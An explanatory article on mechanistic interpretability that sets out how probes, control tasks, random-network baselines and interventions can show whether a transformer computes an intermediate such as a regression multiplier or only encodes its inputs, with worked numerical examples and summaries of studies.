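# How to Tell Whether a Transformer Runs an Algorithm or Only Encodes Its Inputs: Tests Based on Intermediate Variables

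## Why right answers and readable hidden states do not reveal the method

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. An optimiser, rather than a programmer, produces the procedure it follows by adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the training data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out afterwards how the network arrives at its answers. A basic problem for them is that a network can reach right answers by many methods, meaning procedures for computing an output from an input. Knowing the method matters for predicting what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs, and any claim that a model has learned arithmetic, or some physics, is at least partly a claim about its method.

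A transformer takes a sequence as input. In a language model, the sequence consists of words or pieces of words (tokens), while in some small research models it consists of plain numbers. The network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the sequence and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and in left-to-right transformers that predict the next item, it uses only the current position and earlier ones. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each position's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vector, so information from an early layer can pass directly to a late one. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. The model computes its prediction from the last layer's hidden state.

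Transformers can also learn a rule from the input itself, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained very small transformers on series of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, where each y was w times its x. The multiplier w varied between −0.75 and 0.75 from series to series, so the models could not rely on a single value stored in their weights and had to use the earlier pairs in the same series to predict the next y.

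A probe is a small model, often a linear formula, that a researcher trains to predict a chosen quantity from a transformer's hidden states. Its usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the predictions account for. Suppose three inputs have the true values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the probe predicts 0.12, 0.30 and 0.46. The squared errors add up to 0.002. Guessing the average, 0.3, for all three would give squared errors of 0.08, so R² is 1 − 0.002/0.08 = 0.975. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. On data unlike its training data, a probe can do worse than guessing the average, which makes R² negative.

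A probe reads hidden states without changing them, so the glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) classes probing as correlational and recommends adding interventions. In an intervention, the researcher edits a hidden state while the network is running and observes how the output changes. In activation patching, a common kind of intervention, the researcher records activations on one input and inserts them into the run on another.

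### One function, two methods

Suppose a network is given x₁ = 0.5, y₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0.2, and must predict y₂, where y = wx. It could compute the multiplier, w = y₁/x₁ = 0.5, and return w·x₂ = 0.1 (the slope method). It could also compute the ratio x₂/x₁ = 0.4 and multiply it by y₁, which gives 0.1 as well (the ratio method). Kantamneni and colleagues use this example to point out that a network could do the task perfectly without ever computing w.

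The formulas for the two methods are rearrangements of each other, so they give the same answer whenever x₁ is not zero, and more test questions would not distinguish them. The methods differ in the intermediate, the quantity each one computes on the way to the answer, which is 0.5 for the slope method and 0.4 for the ratio method. Real networks only approximate division and multiplication, and the pattern of their small errors might be evidence for one method or the other, but an accuracy score averages over the errors and loses that pattern.

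Networks produced by ordinary training also differ internally in this way. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a single hidden state forward. The networks learned to output, after each bit of a binary sequence, whether the number of ones so far was odd (the running parity). All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find how many of each network's six hidden units carried the parity, the researchers ran the network on three bits and, separately, on three "donor" bits. They then overwrote a chosen set of units in the first run with the activations from the donor run and continued for three more bits. If the chosen units carry the parity, the final answer should follow the donor bits. The researchers tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of bits and recorded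 the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

That result shows less than the arithmetic example in one respect. The number of units reflects how a network stores the parity, and all 30 networks may still follow one rule, flipping a stored bit whenever a one arrives. But the networks differed internally despite having the same task, size and perfect score. Language models that perform alike can also differ internally. Three models of one family, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. In the 1.5-billion model, exactly two attention heads (the parallel components that make up attention) were enough to carry the answer, while the smaller and larger models each needed three.

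He and colleagues also built two networks whose behaviour gives no evidence of which is which. One consists of four noisy parity units wired to one another, and the other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. If an observer sets the input and records the output two steps later, every response has the same probability in both networks, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. If the observer also records one interior unit, about 17 trials are enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 for one network over the other.

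### What a hidden state contains

If outputs cannot show which method the regression network uses, a natural next step is to train a probe for w on its hidden states. Even an R² near 1 would not establish that the network uses the slope method.

But suppose a network uses the ratio method and has received y₁ but not x₂. It cannot yet compute x₂/x₁, so suppose it simply keeps x₁ = 0.5 and y₁ = 0.25 in its hidden state until x₂ arrives. Those two numbers determine w, so a probe flexible enough to divide will return 0.5, and will do as well on every other series. The probe does this division itself, and no part of the network ever divides y₁ by x₁.

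Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never lead a transformer to the same hidden state at the last position. A function that sends different inputs to different outputs is called injective, and it loses no information about its input. The proof assumes that the transformer works left to right on tokens from a finite vocabulary, with a limit on length. Its components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that the common activations GELU and tanh satisfy. Its initial weights must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes below 1.

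The proof fixes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights. Because the network is real-analytic, that function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, as a curve has no area. It is not zero everywhere, because the hidden states differ when the weights are set so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first token at which the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same hidden state. A step of gradient descent cannot map a set of weights that has volume to one that has none, so the probability remains zero during training.

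The experiments agree with the theorem. No two of 100,000 prompts had the same last hidden state in any of the models tested, across about five billion comparisons. Another test used an algorithm that tries candidate tokens one position at a time. Given the hidden states at every position of one layer, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average.

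Different prompts can still produce the same hidden state if two tokens have exactly the same starting vector or if rounding is deliberately coarse, though rounding the weights to four or eight bits produced no such collisions in these tests. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) treats injectivity as a property of an idealised network with continuous parameters. It also measures how far apart real models keep their hidden states, since a tiny separation does not help recover the input in practice. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets the theorem's conditions and that the remaining difficulty is to compute the input efficiently.

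The theorem also does not cover the regression networks above, whose inputs are real numbers rather than tokens. Any continuous function that maps three independent real numbers to a vector of length two must give some different inputs the same vector, and the smallest of those networks had hidden states of length two. Whether the hidden state of such a network preserves its input has to be checked in each case.

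Where the network does preserve the input, the map from input to hidden state is injective, so it can be inverted to recover the input. Any quantity that depends only on the input, such as the multiplier w, the number of vowels in a prompt, or the parity of its length, can then be computed from the recovered input. These two steps together form a perfect decoder for the quantity, whether or not the network uses it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) had already made the practical version of this point: on a lossless encoding, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task. The paper proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself.

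Nikolaou and colleagues regard injectivity as good for interpretability, because a failed probe can no longer mean that the information is missing. But injectivity also makes a successful probe less informative, because the information was bound to be there.

### Information, format and use

Information theory gives an older, shorter argument for the same conclusion. The mutual information between two things is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that no computation on a signal can increase the information it carries about anything else. A hidden state is computed from the input, so it can hold no more information about a quantity than the input does. If the computation is reversible, the hidden state holds the same amount.

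BERT is a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Researchers had been probing those vectors for grammar and treating success as a sign of what BERT knew. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if no two sentences share the same vectors, which they take as a mild assumption, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language rather than about BERT. Using strong probes, they found that BERT's vectors gave more information about parts of speech than a baseline that ignores context in only five of eleven languages. In some languages the estimated gain was negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so the error came from the probes and their limited training data. The paper recommended studying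 how easily the information can be extracted instead, but offered no way to measure this.

The data processing inequality doesn't account for the fact that processing can make information easier to use. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a measure that does, by counting only the information an observer can extract from the data after learning from a limited set of examples. By that measure, processing can add information.

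The review *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates what information an internal state carries from whether its format is usable and whether anything downstream uses it. In its standard example, the signals leaving the retina determine which object a person is looking at, but they need much more processing before a simple decoder can tell a cat from a cup. Similarly, only someone with the key can read the contents of an encrypted file. Whether a format is usable therefore depends on the decoder. Researchers often choose a linear probe because the next layer of a network could do roughly the same readout itself. If a linear probe finds w in the regression network, the network has probably done the dividing. The same result from a large flexible probe would be weaker evidence of this.

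A quantity that can be read from the hidden states but that the network does not use is a byproduct encoding. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, by Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), gives a controlled example. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. Probes could recover the nesting depth, which is the number of brackets open at that point. On the harder versions of the task, predicted and true depth correlated at 0.67, yet removing the probe's directions from the hidden states did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points. Other edits, inside the attention computation, suggested that the directions encoding depth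 and distance help steer attention, so the result shows only that the network can do without the copy of depth that the probe reads from the hidden states.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, consider a chatbot that refuses some requests. If a probe on one layer predicts refusals, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If an edit to the layer changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim that effect for the prompts tested, but has not yet found the refusal mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, similarly distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses, and showing that a component matters from showing what it does. To support a claim about the method, they want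 researchers to name the proposed operation and derive from it which downstream quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same. The edits also need limits, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under mild assumptions, a researcher who may re-describe hidden states in any invertible way can match any network to any algorithm.

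If a network uses the slope method, its hidden states should hold w in a form that later layers can use without a probe. Changing w from 0.5 to 0.3 should change the output from 0.1 to 0.06, because 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Any other change in the output would show only that the edited part affects it. The edit must also leave the stored x₁ and y₁ unchanged. If it changed the stored y₁ from 0.25 to 0.15, a network using the ratio method would also return 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, and the researcher would mistake the ratio method for the slope method.

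## Intermediates and the four criteria

A researcher has to know that the method depends on w before editing w from 0.5 to 0.3. Kantamneni and colleagues write a transformer's computation as Y = g(X, I), where X is the input, Y is the output, g is the method and I is its intermediate. An intermediate is a quantity that the transformer uses during the computation and that is neither an input nor an output. For the slope method, I = w and g(X, w) = wX. For the ratio method, I = x₂/x₁.

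The formula doesn't specify how the network obtains I. To get w, a network could divide one y by its x, average such quotients over all the earlier pairs, or find the w that minimizes the total squared error (least squares). On data without noise, the only kind Kantamneni and colleagues used, these procedures return the same w, so g(X, w) = wX describes all three. The formula also doesn't specify the form in which the network stores I. A network could multiply two positive numbers, w and x, by storing log w and adding it to log x. The definition of encoding therefore has to allow for some function of I as well as I itself.

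From their experiments on y = wx the researchers drew up four criteria for the use of a method g with "an associated, unique intermediate I":

1. Encoding: if the model uses g, its hidden states should encode I.
2. Performance: if the model uses g, it should perform better where it represents I better.
3. Explained variance: if and only if the model uses g, I should account for almost all the variance of some hidden state.
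4. Intervention: if and only if the model uses g, a researcher can edit the hidden states to change I to I′, and the output will change predictably from g(X, I) to g(X, I′).

They classify encoding and performance as correlational evidence, explained variance as weak causal evidence, and intervention as strong causal evidence. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes the formation of a representation (whether a linear probe can decode the feature) from its use (whether later computation relies on it).

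### What the "if" and the "if and only if" commit a researcher to

The encoding and performance criteria are necessary conditions, so failing either one is a reason to reject g, but passing both does not prove it.

The performance criterion is not strictly necessary, though. If two networks both hold w exactly but one multiplies badly, their performance will differ even though both use the slope method. Better encoding should improve the answers only where errors in I limit the accuracy of the output.

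The explained-variance criterion is supposed to show both when a network uses w and when it doesn't. Kantamneni and colleagues reason that, if the model had no use for w, it would be unclear why part of it should be dedicated to storing w. This is plausible, but the measurement is a regression with no edit to the network, so "causal" is too strong a label. The criterion can also fail a network that uses the slope method. To compute w·x₂, a network needs both numbers in one place. If a hidden state holds just those two, with equal variance and no correlation, w explains only half of its variance. The network will then fail unless some other hidden state holds little except w.

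The intervention criterion requires only that some successful edit exists, so one failed edit is weak evidence against g. The researcher may have edited the wrong part of the hidden state. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) documents this problem in a toy transformer and in the language model Llama-2-7B. Probes fitted by ordinary least squares decoded a feature well, but edits along the directions they found did nothing to the output. Probes with a penalty on large weights found directions that did work when the strength of the penalty was chosen by the effect of the edits. A successful edit is also weak evidence if the researcher may search without limits, as the proof by Sutter and colleagues implies.

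A network might also use two methods at once, for example by averaging the slope method's answer with the ratio method's. With x₂ = 0.2, changing w from 0.5 to 0.3 moves the slope answer from 0.1 to 0.06 and leaves the ratio answer at 0.1, so the output becomes 0.08. The criterion does not determine how to classify this case. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that their harmonic oscillator experiments cannot exclude other methods running alongside the one they identified.

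### Why the intermediate has to be unique

If two methods share an intermediate, a network using either of them can pass all four tests for the other. For example, multiplying w by x directly and adding their logarithms are different procedures, but both depend on w, so an edit to w changes the output identically in both. This makes the "only if" half of the explained-variance and intervention criteria false.

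The remedy is to list the rival methods and their intermediates, then test for an intermediate that the methods don't share. For the oscillator, Kantamneni and colleagues compared a method that uses a certain matrix with one that also uses its higher powers, and they tested the second by looking for the matrix's cube. This approach can only show that an intermediate is unique among the listed methods. For an oscillator with friction, the test results were much weaker, and they suspected that the transformer was using a method they had not listed.

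The test data must also separate the candidates. If every series began with x₁ = 1, then w would equal the input y₁ and x₂/x₁ would equal the input x₂. Both methods would reduce to multiplying y₁ by x₂, and no experiment on those series could distinguish them.

### Which algorithm regression transformers run

Researchers looked for an algorithm's intermediates inside regression transformers before the four criteria existed. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) used a harder version of the task, in which each x is a list of numbers and y is their weighted sum, so w is a list of weights. Its main model had 16 layers and hidden states of length 512.

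They first compared outputs, which are more informative here than in the choice between slope and ratio. If x has eight numbers and the model has seen fewer than eight pairs, many weight lists fit the data perfectly, and different algorithms return different ones. The transformer's predictions stayed close to those of least squares, which in this case returns the smallest weights that fit. When the researchers added noise to the y values, the predictions followed ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), with the penalty that is optimal for that amount of noise. Models with one layer came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not very close. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares.

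Such comparisons identify the function a model computes but not the procedure it uses, since many procedures compute least squares. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. An explanatorily faithful explanation must also have intermediate steps that match the model's activations, layer by layer.

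Akyürek and colleagues therefore probed for the moment vector XᵀY and the least-squares weight vector w. When x is a single number, XᵀY is the sum of each x times its y. For the pairs (0.5, 0.25) and (0.2, 0.1), XᵀY is 0.125 + 0.02 = 0.145. The sum of the squared x values, XᵀX, is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Dividing XᵀY by XᵀX gives w = 0.5.

In a model trained on lists of four numbers, probes could first read the moment vector around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12, the order in which the formula uses them. The probes did poorly on the input layer, so they were not doing all the arithmetic themselves. A small MLP probe read both quantities better than a linear probe, which suggests that the model encoded them nonlinearly.

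As a control, the researchers trained a transformer on series that all shared one fixed weight vector, so it had nothing to learn from the earlier pairs. Probes recovered the moments significantly less well from this model, which shows that they do not succeed on just any transformer fed such series. But the control model could discard the earlier pairs, so the probes may have done worse only because the model lacked the information needed to compute the moments. The researchers made no interventions in this analysis and called the evidence preliminary.

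Of the four criteria, this work tests only encoding, and neither quantity it probes for, XᵀY or the least-squares weights, is unique to one algorithm. Gradient descent starting from w = 0 takes its first step in the direction of XᵀY, and the exact formula also uses XᵀY. Both methods produce the least-squares weights, though gradient descent does so only after enough steps. A model running either one would therefore pass both probes.

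These algorithms differ in the series of estimates they go through. In the example above, the network has to divide 0.145 by 0.29. Newton's method can approximate 1/0.29 by repeatedly replacing an estimate m with 2m − 0.29m². Starting from m = 2, the estimates are off by 42%, 18%, 3% and 0.1%, because each step squares the relative error. Gradient descent instead multiplies the error by a constant. With a step size that gives the same 42% error at the start, its errors are 42%, 18%, 7% and 3%.

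Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared predictions taken from successive layers with these two progressions. The predictions matched Newton's method, with each middle layer advancing about as far as three iterations, while gradient descent converged exponentially more slowly. The transformers also handled ill-conditioned data, where the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others and gradient descent struggles. Comparing intermediate estimates is a much sharper test than probing for XᵀY, but it is still correlational, and a different procedure that converges equally fast would produce a similar match.

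Other findings make it doubtful that these models run any textbook algorithm exactly. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) mentions a 2024 study of adversarial attacks, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause wrong predictions. The attacks transferred poorly between transformers and classical regression algorithms. If a transformer were simply running least squares, an attack designed against least squares should also work on it. The attacks also transferred poorly between transformers trained from different random seeds, so the trained models may not even share a method.

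Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, observes that most constructions in this literature show that a transformer could implement gradient descent, but that the experimental evidence that training produces it remains unclear. Hagiwara instead built a transformer by hand that uses the exact formula to fit a straight line with an intercept. It has two layers and vectors of length four. The formula requires dividing by the variance V of the x values. Attention multiplies and adds but does not divide, so the construction uses layer normalisation, which divides each vector by its own standard deviation.

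Hagiwara then trained ten transformers of the same shape on least-squares targets, with a penalty that pushed unneeded output weights towards zero. If a trained network divides by V in the same way as the hand-built one, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second normalisation should track 1/V. Over 1,000 fresh prompts, the correlation between the two exceeded 0.9 in only two of the ten runs and ranged from 0.22 to 0.82 in the other eight. Accuracy did not follow the correlation. One run with a correlation of 0.99 had a mean squared error of 0.000109, while a run with a correlation of 0.35 had an error of 0.000095. The trained networks therefore probably divide in more than one way, even at this size and on this task.

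Hagiwara closely examined the most accurate run, which was one of the two with a high correlation. Its output was almost exactly the least-squares formula, but two parts of the network each carried extra terms that cancelled when added. The hand-built version does not have these terms. According to Hagiwara, the two differ because linear attention can produce the same output from different internal representations. A larger network, with enough layers for many steps, might still learn gradient descent.

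These results do not support a single answer for all regression transformers. Fu and colleagues' result is good evidence that the models they trained do not run plain gradient descent, and Hagiwara's is good evidence that perhaps two very small networks use the exact formula.

### Information, use and the possibility of error

Philosophers have also asked when a pattern of activations represents a property rather than merely correlating with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property.

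Harding ties each criterion to an experiment. The information criterion requires a successful probe. The use criterion requires that the output gets worse when a researcher reduces the information about the property. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects the hidden state towards the true value and checks whether the output improves. For example, if the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it encodes "waltzes" as a verb, then editing the hidden state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should raise the probability that BERT assigns to the sentence being grammatical.

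The correction is a special case of a more general edit, which pushes the encoded property towards any chosen value while a proposed algorithm predicts the effect. This is close to the intervention criterion, but Harding adds the control condition that probes for other properties must give nearly the same readings before and after the edit. The criterion of Kantamneni and colleagues implies something similar, because the input X stays fixed in g(X, I′), but it includes no check for this. Harding accepts that the control will sometimes be impossible. If two properties are so correlated in the data that no edit can change one without changing the other, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

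Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, largely agrees about information and use but rejects the misrepresentation criterion. That criterion is motivated by the idea that correct representations should explain success and incorrect ones failure. Yetman replies that this depends on the algorithm that uses the representation. Someone using an accurate map of Toronto with the compass rose reversed will reliably get lost, while someone whose map is right only about the highways can drive across the city by keeping to them. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task, since a map helps explain a person's ability to travel between any two points in the city.

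The map examples are stronger evidence against Harding's experiment than against the criterion that representations must be capable of error. A map with wrong streets misrepresents them, so it hardly counts against the criterion. But correcting the streets would not improve the highway driver's journey, so an experiment that looks for improvement would miss the error.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi keep the criterion, writing that "to be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent", but their version of the experiment avoids this difficulty. They patch in activations that carry information about the property and test whether the model becomes predictably more likely to mistake its input for one that has the property. In this test, if changing w from 0.5 to 0.3 changes the output from 0.1 to 0.06, that is evidence that the model represents w, even though the edit has made the answer wrong.

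## Is the intermediate encoded? Probes and their controls

A probe for w is easy to train, but its score means little until a researcher knows what else could have produced it. Kantamneni and colleagues applied the encoding criterion to 25 small transformers. They drew 5,000 series of 65 points, each with its own w, and kept every x and w between −0.75 and 0.75. The models had one to five layers, one attention head per layer, and hidden states of length 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. To make the models easier to interpret, the researchers left out layer normalisation. The models could predict series whose w was between 0.75 and 1 in absolute value, a range missing from their training data, so they had learned more than a list of the multipliers they were trained on.

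### Linear probes and Taylor probes

A linear probe predicts w as a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, plus a constant. Kantamneni and colleagues fitted probes at successive depths in each network and for each length of series seen so far. They averaged R² over the lengths and used the highest average at any depth as the model's score. Chance adds little to this score, because a probe with 32 weights fitted to 5,000 series of noise would have an R² of about 0.006 even on the series used to fit it.

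A network may store some function of w instead of w itself, so the researchers designed a "Taylor probe", which tests whether a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers can match a polynomial f(w) = a₁w + a₂w² + … + aₙwⁿ. They use canonical correlation analysis to choose the weights on the powers of w and on the hidden state's numbers that make the two sums correlate most strongly. With n = 1 the Taylor probe is equivalent to the linear probe, and raising n cannot lower the score on the same data.

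Suppose four series have multipliers w = −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and a network stores only w², which is 0.36, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.36. Series with the same w² have opposite multipliers, so the best linear probe for w predicts 0 for every series and has an R² of 0. A Taylor probe of degree 2 sets a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1 and finds a perfect correlation.

But neither a probe nor the network can recover the sign of w from that hidden state. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a transformer might compute wx as √(w²x²), which gives 0.3 for w = −0.6 and x = 0.5, while the right answer is −0.3. A network that stores w² and still answers correctly must get the sign from somewhere else, such as the signs of an earlier x and y. A high probe score for w² therefore leaves part of the method unexplained.

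Higher-degree probes also guard against a misleading linear score. If the multipliers are evenly spread and the network stores only w³, a linear probe reaches an R² of 0.84 because w³ rises with w. A degree-3 probe would reach 1, and the gap would reveal the cubic form.

Both probes take weighted sums of the hidden state's entries, so they miss anything that can only be recovered nonlinearly. For example, neither would find w in a hidden state that holds only x₁ and y₁, because recovering w requires division. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) may describe a real case. It studied a transformer that had to infer w from a single pair, and found that several neurons correlated with w but none determined it alone. Pairs of neurons encoded w nonlinearly.

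### What the probes found for w

In the smaller models, the probes often found no encoding of w. Larger models mostly encoded it linearly, and the change with size was abrupt. Three of the 25 models showed signs of a quadratic encoding: one with 5 layers and hidden states of length 2, one with 4 layers and length 32, and one with 2 layers and length 8. Raising the degree above 2 gave no meaningful improvement. Where a model encoded w well, the encoding was often best at an attention layer. The researchers suggest this may be because attention combines the estimates of w from earlier pairs.

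Kantamneni and colleagues attribute the effect of size to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a larger network starts with more random subnetworks, so one of them is more likely to be close to a good solution. The probe scores do not test this explanation. The smallest models may instead lack room, since a hidden state of length two has to store x, w and any partial results in two numbers.

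A linear or Taylor probe on the raw input, which serves as a baseline, would score 0. Every y in a series is w times an x, and the xs are negative as often as positive, so a weighted sum of the raw xs and ys averages zero whatever w is and correlates with no function of w. A high score on a hidden state therefore shows that the network has combined xs and ys nonlinearly.

A linear probe for w can have a high R² even if the network never divides. Suppose a network only averages the products x·y over the pairs so far. If the xs are evenly spread, a linear probe for w on that average would have an R² of 0.56 after one pair, 0.93 after ten and 0.99 after 64, because the average of x² approaches a constant as the series grows. Averaged over all lengths up to 65, the R² would be about 0.95. A network that multiplied this average by a fixed constant would be taking one step of gradient descent,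 not computing least squares. The two methods differ most on short series, since dividing y₁ by x₁ gives w exactly after a single pair. To distinguish them, a researcher should look at R² for each length as well as the average.

### Control tasks

A probe can also learn a task itself, and a researcher may then wrongly credit the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe could learn on its own. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. They then created a control task with the same 45 tags by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag and using it wherever the word appeared. "Dog", for example, might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, ELMo could not have learned them in training,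 so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes look equally good on the real task alone. Cutting the MLP to ten hidden units preserved its accuracy on the real tags and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the most common way to regularize such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

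The control also changed a comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second-layer probes had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first-layer probes may be more accurate only because word identity is easier to read from that layer.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that a representation lacks the information needed to predict randomly assigned tags. The paper describes a probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on such tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The random tags depend only on word identity, which hidden states carry, so high control accuracy may reflect the representation as well as the probe.

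Random tags work as a control for language because words recur. In the regression task no series recurs, so no probe could predict a random number assigned to a new series, and every probe would pass. A useful control has to keep the superficial patterns that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B (an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

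### Untrained networks and raw inputs

Besides using a control task, which tests the probe, researchers can run the probe on an untrained network to test what the architecture passes on without any learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on the hidden states of BERT with completely random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance. The title refers to a similar result from 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions that predicted emotion because it did not correct for the number of regions tested.

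Random weights scramble the input but don't necessarily destroy the information in it. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on random networks of the same architecture and checking whether the trained network does better. Twenty random networks are enough for a significance test at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048. In the paper's probing test, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Variants that take less compute reinitialise one block of the network, rotate the hidden states at random or shuffle the labels.

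Regression transformers need this control too. A linear probe scores 0 on the raw numbers, but a random network with nonlinear layers might already produce rough products of x and y, which attention would average over the series. As the calculation for x·y shows, such an average can closely resemble w.

The network's own input layer can also serve as the baseline, as in the work by Akyürek and colleagues noted earlier. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) uses a similar control for 12-layer regression transformers, in which the probe receives only the current x instead of a hidden state. This is a weak baseline for any quantity that depends on earlier pairs, because a single x cannot contain it. Beating it shows that attention has brought in information from other positions, which would also happen if the network merely copied the earlier numbers. A stricter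 baseline would give the probe all the earlier pairs.

### Predictors that see only the prompt

A simple program can sometimes guess the probed quantity from the prompt's wording alone. Researchers check for this by training a predictor only on text features, such as word counts, and comparing its score with the probe's.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows why probes need to be compared with text predictors separately for each quantity. Its probes for whether a model would answer correctly beat the best text predictor by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. A probe for whether a question fell after the model's knowledge cutoff reached 98.2%, but text predictors reached 94.0% to 95.2%, mainly because the questions mentioned a year. Only the probe for whether the model would refuse or make up an answer had a clear advantage,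 7.4 points overall and 9.6 points on questions after the cutoff.

Two other studies tested probes where wording is a strong clue. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes for the capabilities a request calls for. Its probes reached 79% on 220 requests with misleading surface cues, against about 62% for text-only predictors. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probes for the kind of reasoning step a model is writing. Its probes beat text-only predictors overall in all three models tested, but the text-only predictors were slightly better at detecting steps that break a problem into parts, because models announce these steps in stock phrases.

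The size of the probe's advantage depends on how capable the prompt-only predictor is. A predictor that uses word counts is weak, and a stronger one might close the gap. In the extreme case of the regression task, a predictor that can divide recovers w perfectly from the prompt x₁, y₁, so no probe can beat it. The comparison is informative about the network only if the prompt-only predictor is about as limited as the probe.

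### Encoding without need

The controls so far test whether the probe itself, an untrained network or the prompt could account for the score. A trained network can pass all of them even if its task does not require the quantity. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this possibility with networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some trained only on sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. Others trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

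Probes were then trained to tell past from present tense, where chance is 50%. For the simplest type of network, which adds up word vectors, they reached 82.2% accuracy when tense had been useless in training and 82.4% when it had been useful. The gaps for the three recurrent networks were also two points or less. Results were similar for probes of whether the subject or the object was singular or plural. The automatic rules used to sort sentences by tense agreed with the probing labels only 89% of the time, so a few present-tense sentences probably remained in the training data, but they seem too few to explain such close scores.

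Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, tense accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%. This was still above chance, and it was again nearly the same whether or not the task had needed tense.

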